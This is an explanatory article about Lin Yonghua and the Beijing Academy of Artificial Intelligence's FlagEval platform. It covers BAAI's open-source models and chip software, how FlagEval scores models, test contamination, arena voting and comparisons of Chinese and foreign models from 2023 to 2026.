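# Lin Yonghua and BAAI's FlagEval: evaluating large AI models in China

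## Lin Yonghua's career and BAAI's open-source programme

Lin Yonghua (林咏华) is a computer engineer and the vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a non-profit research institute that builds large AI models and releases much of its work as open source. In 2023 BAAI launched FlagEval, a platform for testing its own and other developers' large models. FlagEval is part of FlagOpen, a set of open-source tools that also includes models, training data and software for AI chips. Lin oversees BAAI's open-source work and has argued for it in lectures and interviews.

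### From IBM to BAAI

Lin worked on computer systems before turning to large models. The speaker biography at PyTorch Day China, a developers' conference, lists nearly two decades in system architecture, cloud computing, AI systems and computer vision, and more than 50 patents. It also lists two posts at IBM, as director of IBM Research China and as Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical rank. In an interview with Tencent Tech (2023), Lin described leading an IBM project called "AI for AI" from about 2014. IBM released the resulting computer-vision platform worldwide in 2017, promoting it as a way for customers to do without expensive algorithm engineers.

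By Lin's count, about 4,000 AI companies worldwide won funding in 2017, at the peak of the computer-vision boom, and by 2020 the number had fallen to 600 or 700. Face recognition, number-plate reading and factory defect detection had caught on, but most other uses of computer vision never became accurate or robust enough to sell widely. Much of what Lin said in 2023 was about how large models could avoid the same slump.

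The conference biography does not give the year Lin moved to BAAI, and neither does HKU ICB's *Ms Yonghua Lin*, a profile from the Hong Kong institute where Lin teaches part-time. Qian (2021) reported in *IBM to Shake Up China R&D Labs* that IBM was folding its China Research Lab into a larger research group in January 2021, but did not mention Lin. At BAAI, Lin is responsible for the large-model research centre, AI systems and basic software, open-source projects and cooperation with industry.

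BAAI says its founding members include AI companies, Chinese universities and research institutes, and part of its stated mission is to make Beijing a leading global centre for AI. It had nearly 200 full-time researchers in mid-2023. Its funding is less clear. Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025) reports that the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform supported a 2025 release of BAAI's chip software, but does not specify how much of that support was money. BAAI presents itself as neutral, and it doesn't sell products the way a model company does. But it has its own models in the field it evaluates, and its founders include AI companies.

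Lin also chairs a working group at the IEEE, the international engineering association, that is drafting a standard for testing large models. The IEEE authorised the project, P3419, on 21 September 2023. IEEE's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation* describes a standard that would organise tests by capability, task and metric, include both objective and subjective measures, and cover language models as well as models that handle images and other media. The "P" marks an unfinished standard. P3419 was still a project at the start of 2026, and it is absent from the list of new standards that the IEEE (2026) approved between June and September. The IEEE approved a standard with a similar name in September 2025, *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2025), but it came from a different working group, chaired by Dahua Lin.

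### How a foundation model becomes a product

The fullest statement of Lin's views is a lecture given at East China Normal University on 20 June 2023. The newspaper Wenhui Daily printed a version edited by Li (2023), *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落*. In the lecture, Lin explained how a large model is made by comparing the process to schooling.

The first stage is pre-training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and train the model to predict each next fragment of it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Entry-level models in 2023 had a few billion parameters, and many others had tens or hundreds of billions. The result is a foundation model, which has learned general knowledge and the patterns of language, but developers have not yet trained it to behave as an assistant. Lin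 compared this stage to an undergraduate degree.

A developer who wants a model for medicine or law can then continue the same kind of training on specialist text, which Lin likened to postgraduate study. Next comes instruction tuning, the "job training", in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses until it reliably does what a user asks. Lin pointed out that ChatGPT is a tuned dialogue model, not a foundation model. Among BAAI's own models from 2023, Aquila is the foundation model and AquilaChat is the version BAAI tuned for conversation.

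A cheaper way to adapt a model is to put instructions and examples into the prompt each time. Lin thought this was unworkable for most finished products. The model keeps nothing between calls, so every request has to include the whole prompt again, and prompts tend to grow.

BAAI later applied the full sequence to medicine. It continued training a foundation model on medical text and reported a 20% improvement on questions with fixed answers. After it tuned the model on medical instructions, judges preferred the model's responses to the reference answers 82% of the time. These are BAAI's own figures, from Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), and they advertised the data as much as the model.

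Two weaknesses remain after this training. The first is what Lin called the forgetting rate. A model that has seen a text only two or three times can reproduce just a few per cent of it, which benefits copyright holders but is a problem for a company that has paid to train a model on its documents. The second is hallucination, in which a model fluently invents falsehoods. Lin attributed this to errors and outdated facts in the corpus and, more often, to gaps in it. For medicine, law and finance, Lin recommended connecting the model to a searchable external store of facts, but warned that this would not remove hallucination completely.

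The scale of pre-training also changes how engineers work. Lin told Tencent Tech that at IBM, a single server could train a small vision model in two or three days, so the team could change the data, look at the result and try again. Training a large model takes at least two or three months, and Lin compared it to a ten-thousand-tonne ship that is hard to turn. Developers must settle the data mix and the main algorithms before they start. If the model turns out badly, they have to choose between starting over and going back to a saved intermediate version.

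### Why a non-profit should build them

In the lecture Lin called foundation models as important to AI as the CPU is to a computer. One reason, Lin said, was that no single product in AI took more investment, apart from the manufacture of chips. A model with 30 billion parameters cost about 20 million yuan (roughly 2.8 million US dollars at the time), counting data, training, evaluation, staff and computing power, and one with more than 100 billion cost about 40 million yuan or more. Another reason was that products that other companies build on a foundation model inherit its understanding, its knowledge and any leanings it took from its corpus.

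The comparison with CPUs shows why general models matter better than it shows why a non-profit should build them, since commercial firms design and sell most of the world's CPUs. The case for a non-profit depends instead on cost and licensing. If every company trains its own general model, the industry repeats the same large spending on computing power, data and electricity, which Lin described to Tencent Tech as reinventing the wheel. An open model spares companies that expense only if its licence lets them sell what they build on it. Meta's LLaMA was free to download in 2023, but its terms barred commercial use, including of models that others had tuned from it.

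According to Lin's figures, developers outside China released 39 open language models between January and May 2023, including 16 that companies could use commercially. Chinese developers released 11, and only one, a dialogue model, had a commercial licence. There were fewer foundation models, with five from abroad and two from China. Neither of the Chinese ones, Fudan University's MOSS and Tsinghua University's CPM-Bee, could be used commercially at the time.

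BAAI released Aquila, a bilingual Chinese and English model licensed for commercial use, that June. Lin wanted the pre-training data to include Chinese text, arguing that translation cannot supply much of the knowledge that exists only in Chinese, and also wanted the data to meet Chinese data rules. AquilaChat had 7 billion parameters and, after compression to four bits per parameter, could run in 4 gigabytes of memory, half of what Chinese chips for local devices then offered.

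The counts deserve a little caution because they came from BAAI and pointed to a gap that BAAI had just filled, but the shortage in early 2023 looks real. Lin told Tencent Tech that neither opening models nor keeping them closed was right or wrong in itself, and that the choice depended on the kind of organisation.

The gap may not have needed a non-profit to fill it for long. In June 2026, BAAI's list of popular models supported by its chip software included DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, MiniCPM and Hunyuan, all Chinese and mostly developed by companies. By then BAAI had shifted its effort to a different shortage.

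### FlagOpen and FlagOS

Aquila was one piece of FlagOpen, which BAAI introduced in 2023 and revised in June 2024 as FlagOpen 2.0. BAAI's ambition was for it to become the "Linux of the large model era", after the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Synced listed five parts:

- models, among them BGE, a series that helps other models search documents
- data, including instruction sets and text from particular industries
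- algorithms
- evaluation, which is FlagEval
- system software, the layer between models and chips

By then, BAAI had counted more than 47 million downloads of its open models, about 510,000 of its code and nearly 90,000 of its datasets. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly, but the models had evidently spread much more widely than the code or datasets.

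The system software also got its own name, FlagOS, at the same event. It addresses the difficulty of running models on different chips. A model's computation consists of operators, basic steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and each operator needs code that suits the chip. Nvidia has spent years building such code around CUDA, its programming platform, so new models usually work on Nvidia chips first. Other chip makers have to write and maintain their own operators, and update them for each new model and each new version of the common AI frameworks.

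FlagOS adds a shared software layer between chips and the frameworks that model developers already use. Its developers write operators in Triton, an open programming language. A compiler translates the operators for different chips, and plug-ins connect them to the frameworks. In principle, improving a shared operator can benefit many chips at once.

At its launch in 2024, FlagOS worked with eight types of chip, and its general operator library covered 66 of the 127 operators that mainstream models needed. Version 2.1 followed in June 2026 with support for 32 chips from 18 makers, according to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, presented that version and described it as supporting more kinds of chip than any other such system in the world. Version 2.2, released on 30 September 2026, raised the number of makers to 21.

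China.com's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), which reads like a BAAI announcement, reports that the operator count rose even faster, from 564 to 1,454 in one release. Wang had given the June figure as more than 600, so the two counts probably include different things. AI wrote much of the new code. BAAI's generator produced 765 operators in a quarter, and 416 of them gave accurate results on at least five Chinese chips while running at 80% or more of the speed of the chip makers' own versions. Lin had mentioned this use of language models to Tencent Tech in 2023, as an example of one that ordinary people would never notice.

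BAAI's best-known performance claim for version 2.2 concerns an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B. BAAI says FlagOS about doubled the chip's throughput when running the model GLM-5.3-Flash, from 8,520 to 17,360 tokens (fragments of text) per second. Those totals include input and text the system had already stored, so the model did not necessarily write twice as fast. BAAI also estimated costs 19% to 28% below the price of the equivalent commercial service, assuming that 93% of the input was already stored and that the machines generating the text were fully busy. An operator with more varied traffic should expect smaller savings.

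Lin was more guarded about savings in an October 2026 interview with Gao (2026), *对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, conceding that the industry had no standard way to calculate them. She said a small community team can now adapt one model to 12 different chips, whereas model developers used to need a separate team for each chip maker. A chip maker can connect its hardware to the main frameworks with one or two engineers in two or three weeks. She added that companies write off AI hardware over five years while new models arrive monthly, so a chip that cannot run the latest model wastes money. Lin thought the main obstacle was no longer technical but that too many Chinese developers were used to CUDA and did not know an alternative existed. As the founder of that alternative, she has an interest in this explanation, and developers may also have sound reasons to stay with tools they trust.

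Lin had made a related argument a few days earlier in a keynote to nearly 50 university teachers from more than 30 countries. According to China.com's *30多国高校教师齐聚* (2026), she cited World Bank data from 2023 indicating that about 70% of AI-grade computing power is in a handful of regions, and presented FlagOS as a way for poorer countries to use whatever chips they can get.

In the 2023 lecture, Lin mentioned in passing that BAAI had trained a code-writing model on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware, while one of the lecture's five parts was devoted to evaluation. In the published accounts of the two October 2026 appearances, Lin talks about chips and access to computing power but not about how to judge a model's abilities or safety. Both were FlagOS events, which partly explains the difference. The FlagOS team does still test models, rechecking how well a model performs its tasks after adapting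 it to a new chip and before publishing that version.

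## 2023: Lin's case for evaluation and the first FlagEval

BAAI launched FlagEval at its annual conference in June 2023, alongside the Aquila language models and the image-generation model Emu, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Later that month, in the lecture at East China Normal University, Lin explained why testing mattered so much to a developer of large models.

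Lin said that anyone who trains a large model has to focus on both ends of the process, data and evaluation. Her first argument for evaluation was the cost of training. Computing power for a model with 30 billion parameters cost 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars) a day, or 6 to 9 million yuan over a training run of two to three months. The total cost of such a model was 20 million yuan. A fault that goes unnoticed for two weeks therefore wastes about 1.4 million yuan, not including the cost of redoing the work.

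Her other reason was that people use a general model in many different ways. A buyer can judge a number-plate reader mostly by its error rate, because it has only one job. Lin argued that no single measure is enough to judge a general model, so developers need several methods and many sets of questions.

BAAI reported that version 1.0 of AquilaChat had improved only slightly overall on FlagEval. Yet its results rose by about 12% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, by 11% on MMLU, its best-known English counterpart, and by 10% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. Unless those three tests counted for very little in the total, the model must have stayed the same or got worse at other tasks. A customer who looked only at the overall score would have missed these differences.

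### From training checks to the red team

Lin's testing sequence starts while the model is still training, so that engineers can correct a problem as soon as it appears. The *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a system BAAI later built for monitoring a model during training. Once training is stable, the developers begin instruction tuning, and from then on they test the model, adjust it and tune it again.

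At this point, Lin said, questions that a computer can mark are no longer enough, because they can't give an accurate and systematic picture of how well a model writes. People have to read the output. In mid-2023 Lin thought only humans could do this job, although BAAI was trying out ChatGPT as an assistant to its human judges. (ChatGPT was also a competitor of the models it was helping to mark.)

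The version that comes out best then goes to a red team, which Lin describes as a group of people who had no part in developing the model. They act as its users and ask it all kinds of questions, including malicious and tricky ones. Outsiders are useful because developers know what they trained a model to do and can easily end up asking it only about that. Lin did not say how many people BAAI used, what they asked, or how bad an answer would have to be to stop a release.

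Leaving the red team until the end has a drawback. Lin also said that the foundation model largely determines whether the output is biased or ethically objectionable, so problems of this kind may date back to pre-training. By the time a red team finds them, the developer has already spent most of the money.

In October 2023 a user posted a bad result from one of the newer Aquila2 models under the title *效果非常非常差* ("the results are very, very poor") (lucasjin, 2023). BAAI replied that it had done subjective tests before the release and that the model should not behave like this. It asked whether the user had tried the official example and requested any other examples so that it could reproduce the problem. One complaint is weak evidence about a model, but it shows how much a subjective test depends on which questions the testers choose.

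### Four stages of difficulty

Lin compared evaluation to a ruler that people have to keep lengthening as models improve, and divided its history into four stages.

For the previous ten or twenty years, AI tests had mostly measured understanding of images and language. Typical tasks were naming the object in a photograph or deciding whether a review was favourable. People could agree on the answers beforehand, so a program could mark any number of attempts.

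**Generation** is harder to measure because a good answer can take many forms. Lin mentioned that AquilaChat had written the day's essay in ten seconds during the national college entrance exam that June. Somebody has to read such an essay to judge its quality, and another reader may disagree. Lin conceded that it is difficult to keep human judgements consistent and objective. AI assistance had not solved this, and its scores were still far off in many test cases.

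By 2023 people expected models to have knowledge and cognition as well as write fluently. Lin saw the main difficulty as describing the cognitive abilities of all humanity in a testable form. Many testers resorted to exams written for people. An exam samples a subject, so a student who answers fifty chemistry questions well probably knows the rest of the course too, unless the student has already seen the questions. Lin acknowledged that many exam questions had already leaked into training corpora, a problem researchers call contamination, and that scores based on them were therefore skewed.

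In November 2023 BAAI disclosed that its own pre-training data for Aquila2-34B contained test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It withdrew the GSM8K scores and, in a fuller notice, traced the leak to a mathematics dataset with more than 2 million samples. An entry in a public register of contaminated models, *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*, lists both the foundation model and its chat version. The entry relies on BAAI's notice, so it doesn't independently confirm the leak. BAAI deserves some credit for publicly withdrawing its results, but Lin had described this problem five months earlier, and BAAI still published the scores before finding the leak.

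Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had the same worry when they introduced CLEVA, a competing test platform from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They argued that hiding the answers to a test does not remove the risk, since the tests are small and the training corpora enormous. Evaluators could keep the whole test secret and run it themselves, but developers would then have to hand over their models, and many regard the parameters as confidential. CLEVA instead used newly collected material for about a third of its data and a different sample of questions for each round of its ranking. BAAI also used unpublished questions in its later comparisons.

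Lin's last stage was **human-like thinking**. She said that many people want a model to understand and reason as a person does, and that judging a model's mental abilities will take several academic disciplines working together. She proposed no test for this.

The four stages work better as a history of what people expected from AI than as a strict scale of how hard its output is to mark. GSM8K problems require several steps of reasoning, but a program can check their numerical answers. A short poem is much harder to mark, even though it needs far less reasoning.

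### What the first FlagEval contained

In June 2023, Lin said the platform had 22 objective and subjective test sets in Chinese and English, with more than 80,000 items. FlagEval's public code repository describes a broader plan to assess foundation models, pre-training methods, and methods of fine-tuning or compressing models, so that researchers could evaluate techniques as well as individual models. The platform would cover language, vision, audio and combinations of them.

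Several tools in the repository concern images. One tests models that match pictures to text, with data in 12 languages. Another is a collection of prompts for image generators, 1,624 in English and 339 in Chinese. Two annotators independently label each prompt by what it tests: the objects in the picture, their colour, number and position, the style, or details that image generators often got wrong, such as hands. A third annotator settles any disagreement.

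The most detailed outside description of the Chinese language tests is in *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* by Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2023). They date the launch to 10 June 2023 and report that the multiple-choice questions came mainly from C-Eval, a Chinese translation of MMLU, and the 2023 college entrance exam. The open-ended questions came from the Chinese Linguistics and Cognition Challenge (CLCC). In one part of CLCC, human judges marked the answers to 190 questions. In the other, GPT-4 wrote 550 questions, which people then edited, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

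That makes 740 open-ended questions. If FlagEval had no others in Chinese or English, they made up less than 1% of its 80,000 items, a small share given how firmly Lin insisted on subjective evaluation. The reason is probably cost, since a program can mark tens of thousands of multiple-choice answers for the price of the computing power, while people have to read every essay.

Developers had to register and apply before they could score a model on all of FlagEval, as Zeng and colleagues point out. C-Eval, by comparison, let anyone download the questions and upload a model's answers for automatic marking.

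### How an answer becomes a score

One part of C-SEM, a Chinese test that FlagEval published, covers words with several meanings. An invented multiple-choice question like those in that part asks what *baofu* (包袱) means in the sentence "He finally put down his mental *baofu*", with the options (A) a cloth bundle, (B) a burden, (C) the punchline of a joke and (D) a suitcase.

A tester can either have the model write a letter or look at the probability it assigns to each letter as its next output. If the model gives A 15%, B 70%, C 10% and D 5%, the program records B, compares it with the answer key and awards one mark if they match. A model that gave B only 40% would earn the same mark, provided no other option scored higher. The test score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and with four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

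Li and colleagues note that language models are very sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and that FlagEval used a single prompt template for each task. CLEVA used about four on average and reported how far the scores varied between them. Without that range, a reader cannot tell whether a small lead on FlagEval reflects a better model or a prompt that happened to suit it.

Subjective marking takes more steps. FlagEval allows either people or a judge model to mark CLCC, and it published a judge model adapted from Vicuna, an open dialogue model. An example in the judge model's instructions asks whether two statements mean the same thing. The first is that John likes watching films and Mary does too, and the second is that John also likes watching football matches. The reference answer and the tested model's reply are both "not the same".

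The program shows the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Both answers are meant to be scored from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but the program has already given the reference a 10, so the judge scores only the model's answer. The program then converts a 10 into one mark and anything lower into zero. A model that earned a 10 on 133 of 190 questions would therefore score 70%, whatever lower scores it received on the other 57.

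This strict cut-off suits the question about John and Mary, which has a definite answer that a model might phrase in many ways. It works much less well for open-ended writing, because an essay that deserves a 9 gets the same mark as gibberish, and the judge may penalise a good answer for differing from the reference. For open-ended comparisons, FlagEval later added a method that shows people two models' answers side by side, as Zheng, Xuan and colleagues describe in *FlagEval-Arena*.

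### Translated questions

The translated MMLU was an awkward choice for BAAI. MMLU includes subjects such as American history and law, which a Chinese user may rarely need, and translating it adds nothing about China. Lin had wanted Chinese text in the training data because translation was not enough, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the test.

Still, only one of the three main multiple-choice sources was a translation. The other two, C-Eval and the entrance exam, are Chinese, and so is CLCC. A translated test also lets researchers put the same questions to a model in two languages and measure how much worse it does in one of them. Zeng and colleagues, who were promoting a rival benchmark, overstated their case when they wrote that existing Chinese tests used only multiple-choice questions, since their own description of CLCC contradicts this.

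Li and colleagues made a broader criticism, finding that FlagEval had taken four of the seven measures in HELM, an English-language evaluation framework. HELM's measures are accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Li and colleagues also counted 22 existing Chinese datasets in FlagEval, whereas Lin's count of 22 included English ones, and concluded that FlagEval covered some important tasks poorly. They too had a platform to promote, but their criticism is fair for a first version, and Lin's own argument that general models need many kinds of test supports it.

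### BAAI's ranking of its own model

In the lecture, Lin said that AquilaChat had performed best in the latest evaluation with about half as much training data as other models. BAAI had built the model, chosen the tests and announced the result. Lin did not name the competing models or give their scores, so her audience could not check the claim.

Zeng and colleagues got a very different result that August. They asked ten models 11,000 questions that required written answers, in subjects from medicine to accounting, and AquilaChat-7B came ninth. It scored 32.6, against 41.1 for GPT-4, 36.0 for Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat and 34.7 for ChatGLM2-6B, which had fewer parameters than AquilaChat.

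This does not prove Lin wrong, since Qwen-7B-Chat and some of the other models came out after the lecture, and GPT-4 was probably never in the group she had in mind. Most questions were also scored by how closely the answer resembled a reference text, measured partly by shared words and characters, so a correct answer in different words can lose marks. The claim about training data remains untested. But a model that was clearly the best of its size in June would be unlikely to come next to last in August. The safest reading of Lin's claim is that it held for FlagEval's own tests against rivals she did not name.

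BAAI does not seem to have answered either group of critics directly. In the FlagEval repository, it commits to "scientific, impartial, and clear" benchmarks, and the team has published some of its test sets, including CLCC and the first version of C-SEM. Publishing them partly answers the charge that BAAI grades its own models, because outsiders can rerun those tests on Aquila and its competitors, but it also makes the questions more likely to end up in the training data of later models.

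## 2024 to 2026: FlagEval's comparisons of Chinese and foreign models

In the spring of 2024 BAAI published an evaluation of 91 language models from around the world. Skylark2, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, came first in the subjective tests in Chinese, ahead of GPT-4, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s New Large Model, Doubao, Delivers Stellar Performance*.

ByteDance's own figures for Skylark2 were much less favorable. The model scored 64.5 across 11 public test sets, including MMLU and GSM8K, while GPT-4 scored 80.1 in OpenAI's published results. The two companies ran their tests separately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. These figures and the more favorable finding can both be true, because a model can write Chinese that people like and still get more questions wrong.

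ByteDance launched Skylark2's successor, Doubao, on 15 May, and BAAI released a new list in mid-June. Among closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, GPT-4 came first on objective questions with 76.11 points and Doubao-Pro second with 75.96. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, Baichuan3 and Moonshot-v1 followed. Doubao-Pro also came second in the subjective tests, ahead of GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o.

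These figures appear in a Chongqing Evening News article by Wan (2024), *火山引擎AI创新巡展大会 携手川渝企业探索AI转型新机遇*, about a roadshow where ByteDance's cloud business pitched to companies in Sichuan and Chongqing. The article reads like publicity, and the first selling point it gives is that Doubao ranked first among Chinese models in an "authoritative" evaluation. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o is missing from the top five models on objective questions. Either BAAI had not yet run those questions on GPT-4o, or GPT-4o scored below Moonshot-v1, which would be surprising.

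### How much a gap of 0.15 points means

GPT-4 led Doubao-Pro by 0.15 points on the objective questions. Suppose each score was the percentage of correct answers to 10,000 independent questions, though BAAI's real scoring may have been more complicated. The standard error is how much a score would typically change if BAAI drew a different set of questions of the same kind. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

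GPT-4's standard error is √(0.7611 × 0.2389 / 10,000), or 0.43 points, and Doubao-Pro's is almost the same. The standard error of the difference is √(0.43² + 0.43²), or about 0.6 points. Statisticians usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about two standard errors, which is 1.2 points here. The actual gap was a quarter of one standard error. BAAI would have needed roughly 650,000 questions to rank the two models reliably.

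This calculation slightly overstates the role of chance, because both models presumably answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. In that case, only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect their order. A gap of 0.15 points on 10,000 questions is 15 questions. If the models split on 1,000 of the 10,000, chance alone would typically change the difference between their scores by about 32 questions. The lead would reach two standard errors only if they split on 56 questions or fewer, and two models from different companies almost certainly disagreed more often than that.

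GPT-4 and Doubao-Pro were effectively tied on BAAI's questions. That was a good result for Doubao-Pro, which was a month old, but a buyer couldn't tell from it which model was better. Doubao-Pro's ranking as the best Chinese model may be just as uncertain, because Wan gives no score for ERNIE 4.0.

### Unpublished questions

Wan also reports that BAAI and several university teams had written many original test sets that BAAI did not publish. By April 2025, FlagEval covered more than 800 models and over 40 kinds of ability, according to BAAI's *FlagEval evaluation platform* (2025), which also lists evaluation reports from July and December 2024.

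Keeping questions private reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders can't judge whether the questions suit some models better than others. The questions also aren't completely secret, because an evaluator testing a closed model over the internet has to send them to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them for training. Replacing the questions regularly would limit the damage if a developer did keep them.

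### FlagEval-Arena

BAAI also got fresh questions from the public through FlagEval-Arena, a voting site it opened in late September 2024 and modelled on LM Arena, the best-known site of this kind. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before learning which models they were. The site blocks answers that reveal which model wrote them. FlagEval-Arena has six voting choices rather than the four that LM Arena offered (A, B, a tie or both bad), because users who pick a winner also say whether it was better or much better.

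Zheng and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each system a strength, and the chance that one system beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. A program looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes, so the method can compare two models that have rarely been paired. "Much better" counts as a full win and "better" as three quarters of one, although this weighting made no notable difference to the final order.

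In March 2025 OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest text score, 1149. Doubao-Pro followed at 1135, Nanbeige2-Turbo at 1132 and GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at 1125. o1-mini's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of the other three, and the table put all four in first place. This presents small gaps much more honestly than the June 2024 list did. If the site uses LM Arena's scale, o1-mini's 104-point lead over the tenth model means it would win only about 65% of their contests.

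The order generally differed from LM Arena's, mainly, it seems, because the two sites have different voters who ask different things. BAAI promoted its site on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the technical community. In a hand-labelled sample of about 2,000 text requests, 68% sought information, 13% asked for writing, 8% concerned programming and under 2% were mathematics problems. Most strong models handle everyday requests well, which makes them hard to tell apart.

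Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, were not in the top group. This probably has little to do with BAAI's particular voters, because Zheng and colleagues note that Claude also ranked lower in LM Arena's Chinese-language votes.

Some votes reflect factors other than the quality of the answer. Early on, users strongly preferred models that replied quickly over reasoning models that spent time thinking first, so BAAI created a separate mode for the slower models. This preference may help explain why o1-preview scored 75 points below o1-mini, which is smaller and faster.

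Headings, lists and especially bold type were also associated with more votes on FlagEval-Arena, while in LM Arena's data bold type made practically no difference. After Zheng and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, GLM-4-Plus and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo shared first place and o1-mini dropped to third. They caution that the link between formatting and votes is only a correlation, since the well-formatted answers they read were often more thorough.

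Only 15% of votes were ties of either kind, compared with 36% in a sample from LM Arena. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra buttons. That is plausible, but the LM Arena sample came from 2023, when users were comparing different models.

### Debates between models

In November 2024 BAAI presented FlagEval Debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question in Chinese, English, Korean or Arabic. Unlike models in an arena, they respond to each other. Experienced debaters judge the logic, depth and expression, and the audience votes separately. *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes some early failures. One model argued both sides in a single turn, and others agreed with their opponents when they should have attacked them. BAAI reduced these errors by rewriting the instructions.

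BAAI said a few hundred debates were enough to show clear differences between models. It anonymized the models in its published results while their developers were still adjusting them, so readers could not compare Chinese models with foreign ones.

Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu AI and StepFun tuned their own entries for debate, while BAAI set up all five American models, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, along with three Chinese ones. BAAI says that tuning significantly improves a model's debating, so a win for Doubao-Pro over GPT-4o might show only that ByteDance had worked harder on its entry than BAAI had on OpenAI's. Any developer, foreign or Chinese, could ask to take part, but the uneven preparation makes the competition a poor basis for comparing countries.

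### Images and video

The team built FlagEvalMM to test models that handle pictures and video (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One program holds the questions and marks the answers, and another runs the model, so the two can use different machines and software. The code is open, and most of the tests for models that answer questions about images are public, which makes these results easier to check than the 2024 language rankings.

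Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro did best at answering questions about images, with an average rank of 2.1 across the tests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B came next at 4.6, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 6.9. Claude had a better average rank than the Qwen model in English, 4.2 against 5.4, but fell behind overall because its average rank in Chinese was 13.5. Average ranks also don't show how far apart the models' scores are. In mathematics Claude scored 49 and the Qwen model 35, so the overall order would have misled a buyer who needed help with geometry diagrams.

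For FlagEvalMM's ranking of image generators, three people rate each picture on realism, beauty, safety and how well it matches the request. Tencent's Hunyuan-Image led with 73.0, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-Image with 71.7 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with 70.1. The Chinese model Kolors came fourth, but public voters on FlagEval-Arena ranked it first and Hunyuan-Image sixth. One likely reason for the difference is that the FlagEvalMM ranking covers only English requests, because some generators accepted nothing else, whereas most people use the arena in Chinese.

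Software was not ready to replace the human judges. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.76 for how well pictures matched the requests and 0.59 for beauty, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Arena users vote on video clips made in advance because video takes so long to generate. The Chinese generator Kling 1.5 led in March 2025, two places above the American Runway Gen-3, though on only 328 votes.

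### How independent BAAI is

Besides its own models and its ties to AI companies, BAAI has another conflict of interest because it depends partly on the state, which has made AI a national priority. The FlagEval-Arena and FlagEvalMM papers both acknowledge the same grant from China's National Science and Technology Major Project, although Zheng and colleagues add that their views are not necessarily those of their funders.

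A foreign model had the top score in the June 2024 objective list, in the arena's text ranking and in the FlagEvalMM ranking of models that answer questions about images, so the results don't look like crude favouritism towards Chinese models. A more realistic worry is that many small decisions, such as how much of a test is in Chinese or who tunes each model, can tilt a close contest without any bad faith. Testing in Chinese is reasonable for Chinese users, but a lead in Chinese doesn't show that a model is better overall.

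Such decisions are hard for outsiders to examine because the questions are private. BAAI could help by publishing retired questions with each model's answers. Zheng and colleagues planned to release part of their voting data, which would at least let others recalculate the arena's rankings.

### What other evaluators found

Other Chinese institutions ran similar comparisons in 2024. In January, Shanghai AI Laboratory ranked GPT-4 Turbo first on its OpenCompass platform, with 61.8 out of 100. Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 came just behind, according to *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024). Chen Kai, a scientist at the laboratory, warned that the small gap did not mean the models were equal. The Chinese models were close in knowledge and language but still had a long way to go in reasoning.

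That spring, Tsinghua University and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory tested 14 models. Le reports in *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* that foreign models led overall, with "obvious gaps" in writing code and carrying out real-world tasks, while Chinese models did better on Chinese text. SuperCLUE, another Chinese evaluator, compared 32 models in April and also found a significant gap between Chinese models and GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*.

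The University of Hong Kong's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, from early 2024, ranked models separately in Chinese and English. Ernie Bot 4 came first in Chinese, and GPT-4 Turbo came clearly first in English. These results are consistent with Skylark2's win on FlagEval that spring. Together, the reports suggest that the best Chinese models had caught up in everyday Chinese but not in reasoning or code.

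BAAI's June list ranked Chinese models higher than most of these did, but it came out later and included Doubao-Pro, which did not exist at the time of the other tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory got a similar result that month with questions from the college entrance exam. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 303 out of 420 and GPT-4o 296, and all seven models failed mathematics, according to Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions*. Like BAAI, the laboratory tested a model of its own, InternLM2, which came third.

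### 2025 and 2026

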